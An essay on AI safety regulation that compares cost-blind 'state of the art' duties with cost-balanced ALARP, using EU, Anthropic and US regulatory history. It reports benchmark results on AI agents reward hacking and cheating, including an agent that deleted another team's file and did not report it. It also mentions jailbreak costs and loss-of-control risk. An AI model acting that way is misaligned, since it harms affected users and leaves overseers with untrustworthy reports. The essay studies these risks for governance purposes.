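ALARP's standard also rises over time, but more slowly. The good practice that HSE inspectors look for improves, and the first developer's tests make it harder for rivals to claim that the monitor does very little. But cost still limits what rivals must copy. Suppose a rich developer spends $100 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Under ALARP, at $10 million a life and with a disproportion factor of 10, no rival would have to spend more than $800 million to match it, whereas a cost-blind "state of the art" duty would make every rival spend the $100 billion.

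### Two promises to keep up with the best

The EU's Code of Practice comes close to setting a standard for frontier AI that rises with the state of the art regardless of cost. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that taking appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art". The one exception is that a developer may use a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the systemic risk "conclusively".

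Cost does not exempt a developer. The Code's principle of proportionality ties the developer's efforts to the size of the risk, not to the expense, though small and medium-sized companies may get simpler ways to comply. For other developers, the exception is narrow. It would probably cover a model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen, but a developer could hardly use it for a highly capable model that might deceive its testers.

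The clause is weaker than it looks because it includes the word "often" and appears in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the rest. The commitments that follow are firmer, but they cover documents and testing rather than the safeguards themselves. Signatories must keep their safety frameworks at least state-of-the-art, and must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out a model's hidden abilities and to check whether its safeguards survive attack.

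The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises "general upleveling". If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the most important risks significantly better than its own, and it could match that safeguard at comparable or lower effort or cost, it will make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed the competitor's standard. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

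This test compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's cost, whereas ALARP compares cost with the risk removed. If a competitor spent $1 billion on a safeguard that would cost Anthropic $3 billion, perhaps because Anthropic's systems work differently, the promise would probably not apply. ALARP would still require the safeguard if it removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a reduction worth $80 billion.

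The same policy contains a stricter promise, with no exception for cost, about "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their overall level of risk reduction and delay its own models until it can do so. The promise is therefore suspended if any of those competitors is careless, whereas the Code's clause needs only one careful company to raise the standard for everyone.

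### What a lagging developer would have to do

The gap between the best and worst developers is wide. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which gives results for frontier models on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan treats the results of this benchmark as evidence about loss of control.

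Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how the test works. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The results for five of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
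|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a developer's model cheated as often as Grok 4.7, the Code's clause would require the developer to adopt the methods that bring cheating down to about 1%, whatever they cost, or show conclusively that a model that cheats in half its runs poses no systemic risk. Under a promise like Anthropic's, the developer would first ask whether it could match OpenAI for about what OpenAI spent. A company with fewer safety researchers might honestly answer no. If it answered yes, it would have to make an effort, but could keep selling the model meanwhile.

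Even under the Code, the developer might not know what to adopt. Gray Swan reports how often a model cheats but doesn't explain how OpenAI trained its model to cheat so rarely, and a rival cannot copy that method if OpenAI keeps it secret. Google would find it harder to claim that it doesn't know what to adopt, because one of its own models cheats in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%. Some of that gap, though, may come from differences in the two models' capabilities.

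Small gaps are hard to prove. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A regulator could easily show that Grok 4.7 lags behind the leaders, but would struggle to show that Anthropic lags behind OpenAI.

Which developer is ahead depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But in tests of safeguards against biological misuse, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 6.2% chance of getting through with Gemini 4 Neon and a 2.9% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. A duty to follow the state of the art would therefore make Google and OpenAI each learn something from the other.

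The same is true of the companies' written safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 54%. If every company matched the best score on each criterion, the median company would triple its score of 18% and still be far from full marks. Even the world's best safeguards may not be good enough, so a "state of the art" standard would need a separate limit on how much extinction risk may remain.

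### When the phrase means ordinary practice

The ratchet depends on "state of the art" meaning the best anyone has shown to be possible, but people often use the phrase for something more modest. The German judges in *Kalkar* distinguished the state of the art from the rules that most practitioners accept. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, puts it much closer to those rules, describing it as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. The Code's glossary uses the more demanding sense, placing the state of the art beyond best practice, at the forefront of research, governance and technology.

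If "state of the art" means generally accepted practice, the legal minimum is closer to the median of *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ* than to the maximum. Among the five models in the table, the median rate of cheating is 8.0%, ten times the best model's rate. One developer's invention does little to raise the median. With five developers at the same level, three would have to adopt a new safeguard before it became the median, and the law would not require any of those three to do so. If three of the five later dropped the safeguard to save money, the median would fall, and the other two could lawfully drop it as well.

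Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as the standard. In the 1932 tugboat case, the court required a radio that most tugs did not carry. It is easy to tell whether a radio receives weather reports, but much harder to compare AI safeguards. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models improve. A court that could not tell which safeguard was best might require only what most companies used, since that is easier to establish.

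Outside researchers are trying to make the comparison easier. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using the nonprofit's automated tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

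FAR.AI also published a minimum standard built entirely from defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI argues that closing the gap needs no scientific breakthrough, because developers have described the missing defences publicly and run them in their own products. A regulator would need almost exactly this evidence to prove that a safeguard is practicable. FAR.AI intends to raise the standard as attacks and defences change, so the minimum would follow the leading companies rather than the typical one. But no law currently requires developers to meet it, and FAR.AI warns that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

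Governments have been more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements. It has good reason to involve developers, who know the most about their own systems. But if they must all agree on a practice before it counts as best practice, the slowest company can block it, and the agreed practices are likely to resemble what most of them already do.

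### Safeguards that would bind their inventor

A cost-blind duty that rises with the state of the art can discourage developers from inventing safeguards. A developer that proves an extremely expensive safeguard works must then adopt it, as must every other developer. If its researchers suspect that a line of work will lead to a $100 billion obligation, its managers have a reason to cancel it. This incentive is weaker under ALARP, because developers don't have to adopt a safeguard that turns out to be very expensive and barely useful.

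The US Department of Justice accused American carmakers of suppressing pollution controls in much this way. In January 1969 it filed *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, an antitrust suit against the industry's trade association and its four main members: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The government alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. A 1955 agreement to share patents, though it sounded public-spirited, meant that no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. The government also alleged that the companies had agreed to install new devices only on dates acceptable to all of them.

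A 1960 California law had given the carmakers a motive to delay. It made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once a state board had certified two workable devices, so the duty began only when somebody proved that it could be met. The carmakers told the state that they could not have controls ready before the 1967 models. In 1964, however, the board certified four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own technology.

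The antitrust case ended later in 1969 with a settlement. The companies admitted nothing, but agreed not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls and to license, free of charge, the patents they had shared. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether there had been a conspiracy. The events of 1964 are still awkward for the carmakers, who did not find that they could meet the earlier date until other companies had made it compulsory.

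Outsiders would find it harder to show that a new safety measure works in AI than in cars. A parts supplier could buy a car and fit a device to it, but an independent researcher cannot add an internal monitor to a model whose weights are secret. The researcher can test the idea on a smaller, openly available model, but the developer can reply that the result would not carry over to its own.

So far, leading developers have published at least some of their safety methods. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out guidelines based on the company's own experience, including guidelines on technical safeguards and on investigating misalignment incidents. It also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.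 OpenAI probably would not have argued for this requirement if it were afraid of binding itself.

But developers lose fairly little by publishing their safeguards while the main ratchet in force is a recital in a voluntary code. A strict ratchet might encourage a leading company to publish the safeguards it already uses, because its rivals would then have to pay for them too. It would have much less reason to investigate safeguards that it could not easily afford. If so, carmakers and AI developers could behave differently in public and still both be tempted to avoid research into expensive safeguards, and regulators seldom examine research budgets.

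The Code gives some encouragement to invention. Its recitals say that a developer that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently advances the state of the art, and that its method should be considered for wider use. They also encourage targeted methods, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons but not useful medical research. A rising, cost-blind standard helps here, because a developer that already has to pay for an expensive safeguard gains directly by finding a cheaper one. It provides no comparable reward for developing the expensive safeguard in the first place.

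### Comparison with the weakest rival

Comparing developers with each other can also lower standards if each measures itself against the worst. This happens when a company judges its model by marginal risk and uses other developers' models as the baseline.

Imagine five developers whose models could all help an attacker to the same extent, and none of which has a filter. The attacker needs only one of them. If one developer adds a filter, the attacker moves to another model, so each developer can truthfully report that its own lack of a filter adds almost no risk. All five reports may be accurate, although the attack would be impossible without the five models. The standard that results is roughly

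min(*p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*),

the protection offered by the weakest developer. When that developer loosens its safeguards, the baseline drops and every other developer can justify doing the same.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for considering what its rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Its policy allows it to rely partly on marginal risk when the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, but it must then acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, compare its safeguards with competitors', and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight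 body, must both approve the risk report.

These conditions make it harder for the company to use a falling baseline unnoticed. The baseline could still fall, because the board and the trust could approve each reduction for the same honest reason as the last.

Marginal risk is a real consideration for misuse, since FAR.AI's results suggest that extra protection on the best-protected models achieves little while an attacker can turn to the worst-protected. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would still leave Grok 4.5 breakable for $58. Bringing the two weakest of the four models up to the level of the two strongest would make the cheapest attack more than 240 times as expensive. A state-of-the-art duty would put pressure on the developers of the two weakest models, whereas marginal-risk reasoning gives them an excuse not to improve and gives the developers of the two strongest a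 reason to do less.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. The risk that a developer's model escapes human control adds to the risk that a rival's model does. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 5%. A developer that cites its rivals' carelessness is therefore mostly describing an additional danger, unless its own restraint would let a more dangerous rival take the lead.

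The Code lets a developer skip some of the process if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", but only under conditions that keep the baseline fairly steady. The reference model must have gone through the full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must not score noticeably higher on capability tests, and the developer must know in detail how the reference model works. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The weakest part is the allowance for older models, which can serve as a reference without passing the Code's process, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

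### Best available techniques in European industry

European pollution law avoids some of these problems by having public authorities raise the standard over time. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers about 50,000 installations, including power stations, refineries and large pig farms, and requires them to use the "best available techniques". A technique counts as "available" only if the industry could adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, but it does not have to be in use in the plant's own country. Officials therefore consider cost when they set the standard for a whole industry, which prevents a technique that only one rich company can afford from becoming binding on everyone else.

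The European Commission runs the process through an office in Seville, where governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what real plants achieve. The office drafts a reference document for each industry. After a vote by the member states, the Commission adopts the document's main conclusions as binding law, usually with a range of emission levels. Each plant's permit must keep its emissions within that range, and existing plants have four years to comply. The Commission aims to revise each document every eight years.

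A plant's operator can ask for a weaker limit if the cost of reaching the standard would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The reason must lie in the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics, and the operator's lack of money is not enough. The authority must give its reasons, and it cannot exceed the fixed emission limits that the directive sets for certain kinds of plant. Since legislators changed the rules in 2024, authorities must set the strictest limits that the plant can achieve, whereas a permit could previously use the lax end of the range.

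This standard keeps rising partly because it takes cost into account. Companies have less to fear from a new technique when officials will ask whether an ordinary plant can afford it, and when an unusual plant can apply for an exception without weakening the rule for the others. The minimum standard in American law on toxic air pollution is also based on the best-performing plants, but it is set without considering cost.

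Frontier AI would be harder to regulate this way. The Seville process compares many similar plants with measurable emissions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, a published comparison could easily reveal a company's secrets, and a single company's objections would carry more weight. The timetable is also far too slow, because an eight-year review followed by four years to comply could leave a proven safeguard optional for twelve years.

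The chairs recommended reviewing the Code more often, about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter in July 2025, they also asked for a unit within the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, because no one was assigned to do so at the time. Without such a unit, officials would have to rely on companies to tell them what the state of the art is while holding those same companies to that standard.

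## Whether cost-blind laws ban too much or go unenforced

Critics of cost-blind laws complain both that the laws ban things that do almost no harm and that nobody enforces them. Both complaints can be true, because a regulator whose only lawful order would ruin an industry may decide to give no order. American laws on food additives, air pollution and workplace health are useful for testing both complaints, because Congress told regulators to disregard cost entirely or almost entirely.

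### Why a stricter law might protect fewer people

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued that American agencies set too few standards, partly because the ones they did set were too strict. He followed it with a book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988). In 1990, Sunstein made a similar argument about strict statutes in general.

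The argument has a simple form. Suppose regulators deal with *N* hazards, each of which kills *H* people a year, and each rule removes a share *s* of the deaths. The number of deaths prevented is then

*N* × *s* × *H*.

A stricter law raises *s*, but Mendeloff claims that it also lowers *N*. The article compares an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with an agency that issues five, each cutting exposure by 50%. If every hazard kills 100 people a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the strict agency prevents 95 deaths and the lenient one prevents 250. The strict agency prevents more deaths only if it issues more than about half as many standards as the lenient one.

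Mendeloff gives several reasons why *N* would fall. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, typically sought the strictest standard that would survive in court. Its staff then needed years to gather enough evidence to satisfy judges and White House reviewers. Industry sued over every major standard except a 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, and that limit was less strict than was technically feasible. Politicians may also accept a high cost per cancer prevented more readily when few standards impose it. Many people who would let an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 cancers would probably balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

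There was fair evidence that some standards were too strict. Wage studies valued preventing a death at between $200,000 and $5 million in the money of the time. OSHA's arsenic standard cost about $20.2 million for each cancer death it prevented, and its benzene standard $18.9 million. But its asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death prevented, below the lowest wage-study value, and accounted for almost 90% of the deaths prevented by the five standards compared.

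Mendeloff called the evidence that strictness had reduced the number of rules a "much weaker empirical case" and listed other causes, including the difficulties of starting a new agency, a shortage of good staff and uncertainty about the science.

### A ban on anything that causes cancer

Critics of cost-blind law often cite the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. Under the clause, no food additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congressman James Delaney proposed the language after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Scientists told Congress that they could not identify a safe dose of any carcinogen. The court explained in *Les v. Reilly* (Schroeder, 1992) that officials could use scientific judgement to decide whether an additive caused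 cancer. Once they decided that it did, they had no discretion to allow it, however small the risk or large the benefit.

The Delaney clause is stricter than a duty to reduce risk as far as possible. Under such a duty, a food company could keep using an additive after doing everything feasible to make it safer, whereas the Delaney clause bans the additive outright. An equivalent AI law would ban the release of any model that testers found gave even slight help in making a pathogen.

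The clause met its first major public test in 1977, when Canadian studies linked the sweetener saccharin to cancer in rats. The FDA proposed a ban, and according to American Heritage, its officials pointed out that the law gave them no choice. In April they offered to let companies sell saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared foods or drinks. But in November Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (U.S. Congress, 1977), which stopped the FDA from acting against saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels. The ban never took effect, and the FDA formally withdrew its proposal in 1991 because of newer studies. Congress later repealed the warning requirement too.

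Pesticides caused a longer dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed residues of four pesticides in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products. In 1988 it found that all four caused cancer but kept the permissions in place because it considered the risk "de minimis", or too small to matter legally. Congress's auditors at GAO reported that EPA generally treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less as negligible. In *Les v. Reilly*, the court held that the Delaney clause allowed no such exception.

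EPA's position was defensible. The clause applied when a pesticide became more concentrated during processing, but for raw food the law let officials weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. The National Academy of Sciences had suggested in 1987 that strict enforcement might remove some pesticides while leaving more dangerous ones in use, because those did not concentrate. The judges replied that only Congress could change the law. EPA then proposed to revoke the permissions for processed foods. Its own policy also required it to revoke the matching permissions for raw foods, but it had not done so when GAO reported in 1994. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. Cross's *The Consequences of Consensus* counts this change among the "dangerous compromises" of that year's reform.

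The FDA was slow to apply the clause to the dye Red No. 3, and the danger it eventually acted on had been found only in rats. In 1990 it ended the dye's use in cosmetics after rats developed thyroid tumours, but left the dye's 1969 approval for food in place. Consumer groups petitioned against that approval, and the FDA revoked it "as a matter of law" (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA found that the dye caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply, 37 years after the FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics.

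Red No. 3 is the clearest sign of weak enforcement. The rest of the history better supports the complaint that the clause banned too much, since EPA acknowledged that officials applied it literally for its first thirty years. When the results became unacceptable, elected politicians changed the law in public. Changing the law openly is easier to defend than quietly not enforcing it, but it weakens the claim that a statute protects people more durably than a company's promise, such as the pause commitment Anthropic dropped from its framework.

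### Eight toxic pollutants in twenty years

The complaint about enforcement is much stronger for toxic air pollution. In 1970 Congress told EPA to limit each hazardous air pollutant at a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". By 1990 EPA had listed only eight pollutants, including mercury, asbestos and benzene, and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* put toxic emissions at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year and the resulting cancer deaths at 1,000 to 3,000 a year.

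Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, helps explain the delay. Scientists knew that it caused cancer but could not find a level of exposure without risk. If "ample margin of safety" meant no risk at all, EPA would have had to forbid every emission and perhaps close a whole industry. EPA took almost three years to set a standard after the discovery that vinyl chloride caused cancer in people. Mendeloff cites the lawyer David Doniger, who thought EPA was slow because it was reluctant either to defy the law's literal meaning or to shut the industry down. Doniger later represented an environmental group that wanted the literal meaning enforced, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of strict law.

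That later case was *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987). The judgment describes how EPA escaped the dilemma by reading a test very like ALARP into the statute. Factories had to use the best available control technology, but EPA would not demand zero emissions if the cost of closing the industry was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. EPA expected its 1976 standard to cut emissions by 95%. It had estimated that uncontrolled emissions caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants, so at most about one a year would remain.

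An environmental group sued because EPA had considered cost and technology. To settle the case, EPA proposed a stricter standard in 1977, with zero emissions as the eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because it considered some of the costs unreasonable.

The 1987 court rejected both sides' positions. It found no sign that Congress wanted to forbid all emissions whenever science could not identify a safe level. But according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the court also found that EPA had acted improperly by considering cost and feasibility when it decided what level was safe. EPA had to decide that on health grounds alone, and could consider cost only afterwards, when it chose how much extra safety margin to add.

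For seventeen years, nobody could be sure whether EPA could consider cost. *Vinyl Chloride* (Marchant and Brownell, 1989) says that a "fundamental dispute" over which factors EPA could consider had hampered the agency's work. This diagnosis differs from Mendeloff's because a law can be strict without being ambiguous. Officials applying the Delaney clause, for example, at least knew what it required. The EU AI Act's unqualified duty to "mitigate" systemic risks could create the same ambiguity.

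EPA issued standards faster after Congress rewrote the section in 1990 to base them on what control technology could achieve, and it has since issued them for more than 230 categories of polluter. The old wording was probably part of the reason for the earlier slow pace. But Congress also supplied a list of 189 pollutants, so EPA no longer had to justify each listing, and the change of wording therefore doesn't explain all of the increase.

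### Medical device makers and the separate document

Companies may also comply with a cost-blind duty only on paper. Before the European Commission objected to cost balancing in 2010, medical device makers normally scored each risk and left alone the ones that were both unlikely and minor. Afterwards they had to reduce those risks too. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found advice in a trade publication to keep cost analyses in a separate document, which suggests that some makers went on weighing costs.

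If this is typical, the strict wording changed the paperwork more than the devices, and led manufacturers to move their economic reasoning to a file the certifier would not see. Under ALARP, manufacturers would have included the same analysis in their case, and an inspector could have challenged its assumptions.

However, the evidence is slight, consisting of consultants' advice and the certifiers' report that they were unsure where manufacturers should stop. Nobody counted how many companies kept separate files, or how many safeguards companies left out because of what those files contained. Companies also have a legitimate reason to record what safety measures cost, since they have to budget for them.

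### Air quality standards set without regard to cost

The Clean Air Act also contains the best counterexample. For common pollutants such as ozone and fine particles, it requires EPA to set national limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Federal judges had held since 1980 that EPA could not consider cost in setting them. When EPA tightened the ozone and particle limits in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states asked the courts to change the rule against considering cost.

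The challengers lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). According to an EPA (2015) summary, the Court held that the law "unambiguously bars cost considerations" from the process of setting the limits. The challengers had made a risk-risk argument that a very expensive standard could damage health by closing industries and making workers and consumers poorer. The Court agreed that this could happen but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. EPA could, for example, waive a deadline for a plant whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. It also had to consider cost when setting emission standards for new plants and cars.

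This cost-blind rule was enforced. EPA credits the Clean Air Act with preventing 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. It also cites a study that linked the fall in fine particles in American cities between 1980 and 2000 to about seven months of extra life expectancy. Neither figure isolates the effect of ignoring cost, because many of the Act's other provisions take cost into account. The 1990 figure also comes from the agency that runs the programme, although outside experts reviewed the report. Still, the success of a programme built around cost-blind standards counts against the claim that such standards must fail.

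The most likely explanation is that the national limits apply to the air and not directly to any factory. EPA could announce that a city's air contained too much ozone without ordering a single plant to close. The harder decisions came later, when officials chose which polluters had to cut emissions, by how much and how soon, and the law often let them consider cost in making those choices. The health standard for vinyl chloride, by contrast, applied directly to factories, so EPA had to face the possibility of closing an industry before it could act.

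Legislators could similarly set a cost-blind goal for catastrophic AI risk and decide later how to divide the work among developers. But a city that misses its ozone limit can try again the following year, and the programme saved lives even though many American cities missed their limits for years. Extinction is irreversible, so a goal of preventing it would have to be met without such failures.

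### Cotton dust and the slow pace of workplace rules

American workplace law goes almost as far in disregarding cost. For toxic materials, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health. Textile companies challenged OSHA's 1978 limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, because the agency had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that "feasible" meant capable of being done and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility. Cost still mattered, but only if a standard would destroy an industry, because such a standard was not considered feasible.

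Just after the decision, Mendeloff predicted that it might leave workers worse off, because OSHA would become even more reluctant to start new standards if it had to make them stricter than it wanted. OSHA was certainly slow in the years that followed. Seventeen years after it opened, it had completed only 24 health regulations for specific substances.

But OSHA had been slow before 1981 too. In its first decade it regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits. It had yet to act on more than thirty limits recommended by the government's research institute. The Supreme Court had also made OSHA's task harder in 1980, when it overturned a benzene standard because the agency had not first shown that the risk was significant. That requirement slows the regulator whatever weight it gives to cost. The record is therefore consistent with Mendeloff's prediction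 but gives it little support.

The cost estimates themselves may also be too high. In 1995, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed eight OSHA rules, including the one on cotton dust. For many of them, companies had complied for considerably less than OSHA had predicted, often by finding cheaper methods or modernising equipment at the same time. Economists at the research institute Resources for the Future studied a larger group of rules in 2000 and also found that regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. This was partly because some rules had reduced pollution less than regulators expected, which meant companies had done less work.

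Such errors matter more under a cost-balanced duty, because a company can use a high forecast to refuse a measure, and nobody then finds out what it would have cost. In the earlier example, a developer required to spend up to $800 million could refuse the $1 billion safeguard. If engineers would have found a way to build it for $500 million once they had to, the refusal was a mistake. The look-back studies don't show how often this happens, because they cover only rules that took effect, and regulators may have abandoned the proposals with the most ruinous costs.

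### Balancing can fail in the same ways

EPA regulated very few substances under both a cost-blind law on toxic air pollution and a cost-balanced law on toxic chemicals, which suggests that strictness was not the main reason for the shortage of rules. The cost-balanced law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, let EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable" risk, a test that included economic effects. Mendeloff records that by 1981 EPA had authority over 55,000 existing chemicals and had made rules for three groups of them: asbestos, PCBs and chlorofluorocarbons. A committee had sent it 42 priorities for testing, and it had dealt with three.

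EPA's attempt to ban asbestos later showed the weakness of the balancing test. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. EPA hardly used the power again, and in 2016 Congress told it to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. Balancing had given companies another ground for suing, much as strictness did in Mendeloff's account of OSHA.

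ALARP avoids that difficulty by putting the burden of proof on the duty holder, but compliance can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. A recently completed safety case was supposed to show that Nimrods met the ALARP standard. The Nimrod Review (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case could have found the design flaws that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they saw their job as documenting that belief.

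A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake. A model that has run for a year without a disaster will seem safe to the people who built it, and a team that expects to find the risk acceptable may search less hard for evidence that it isn't. Nobody can yet inspect a large model as thoroughly as the Nimrod engineers could inspect their aircraft, pipe by pipe. But the same mistake is possible under a cost-blind duty, because someone with the same assumptions could also have certified that the risks were as low as possible.

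Nuclear power has the opposite problem. A taskforce appointed by the British government reported in November 2025 that over-cautious regulation had made nuclear projects slower and more expensive, often without a matching gain in safety. The taskforce wanted a clearer understanding of when a risk was already low enough. In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", and the underlying assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

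A cost-balanced duty can become nearly prohibitive because arguing against a measure can cost a company more than adopting it. Suppose a company loses $20 million for each day a project is late, and would need 30 days to persuade the regulator that a measure is grossly disproportionate. The company would save money by adopting any measure that costs less than $600 million, even one that does almost nothing. It will usually give in, the measure becomes good practice, and the regulator expects it from the next company. For AI, where a few weeks' lead over a rival may be worth a great deal, this could make an ALARP duty much stricter in practice than its formula suggests.

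Both reviews came from governments that wanted more nuclear power, which is a reason for some caution about their findings. It is also hard to prove that a precaution was unnecessary in an industry where serious accidents are rare, since the precautions may be partly why.

### What the cases can show about AI

Commentators chose these examples selectively. The Delaney clause and the first air-toxics programme are famous because they went badly, while defenders of strict law prefer to discuss clean air. Nobody has compared how often regulators used cost-blind and cost-balanced laws in a representative sample of safety laws. The cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how likely it would be under a new AI law.

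Some of these mechanisms also apply to AI. Catastrophic AI risk resembles a carcinogen with no known safe dose, because no one can identify a level of capability at which the risk is zero. A regulator told to eliminate the risk would have to choose, as EPA did with vinyl chloride, between closing the industry and reading the law less strictly. In 1987 the court refused to infer a ban from the words "ample margin of safety", which suggests that judges would also hesitate to infer one from "as far as possible".

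The Delaney clause points to a danger in any law that attaches a severe, automatic consequence to a finding. Officials kept discretion over whether an additive caused cancer, so anyone who wanted to avoid a ban had to contest that finding. If a law banned every model that increased the chance of a pandemic, developers would have a strong reason to avoid tests that might reveal an increase, and officials who feared the consequences of a ban might demand impossibly good evidence. The law would also become stricter as tests improved and detected smaller effects. A duty to add safeguards creates less of this pressure, because a bad test result leads to more work on the model but not necessarily to its withdrawal.

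The harms in these cases were also limited, which affects how serious each kind of mistake is. By EPA's own highest estimate, its delay of almost three years over vinyl chloride allowed fewer than 60 cancers. A three-year delay in requiring a safeguard that would remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 24,000 lives. Overregulation looks less serious by comparison, since wasting $1 billion on a useless safeguard is a small loss compared with missing a real reduction in the chance of extinction. Defenders of a cost-blind duty can therefore fairly say that Mendeloff's figures for arsenic and benzene do little to weaken their case.

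But by the same arithmetic, non-enforcement is much worse. If strict wording did cause regulators to hold back, a cost-blind duty would do the most damage in the cases where its supporters most want it. Mendeloff's remedy, a larger number of milder rules, would also help less with AI. EPA and OSHA had hundreds of carcinogens to regulate, and could save many lives by regulating more of them moderately. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few catastrophic hazards, so regulators could not easily make up for a weak rule on loss of control by regulating other hazards.

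Each decision would also matter more. A plastics factory can close without much effect on national policy, but a government may see a leading AI developer as essential to its economy and defence. Officials hesitated to shut down vinyl chloride producers, and they would probably be even more reluctant to block such a developer's newest model.

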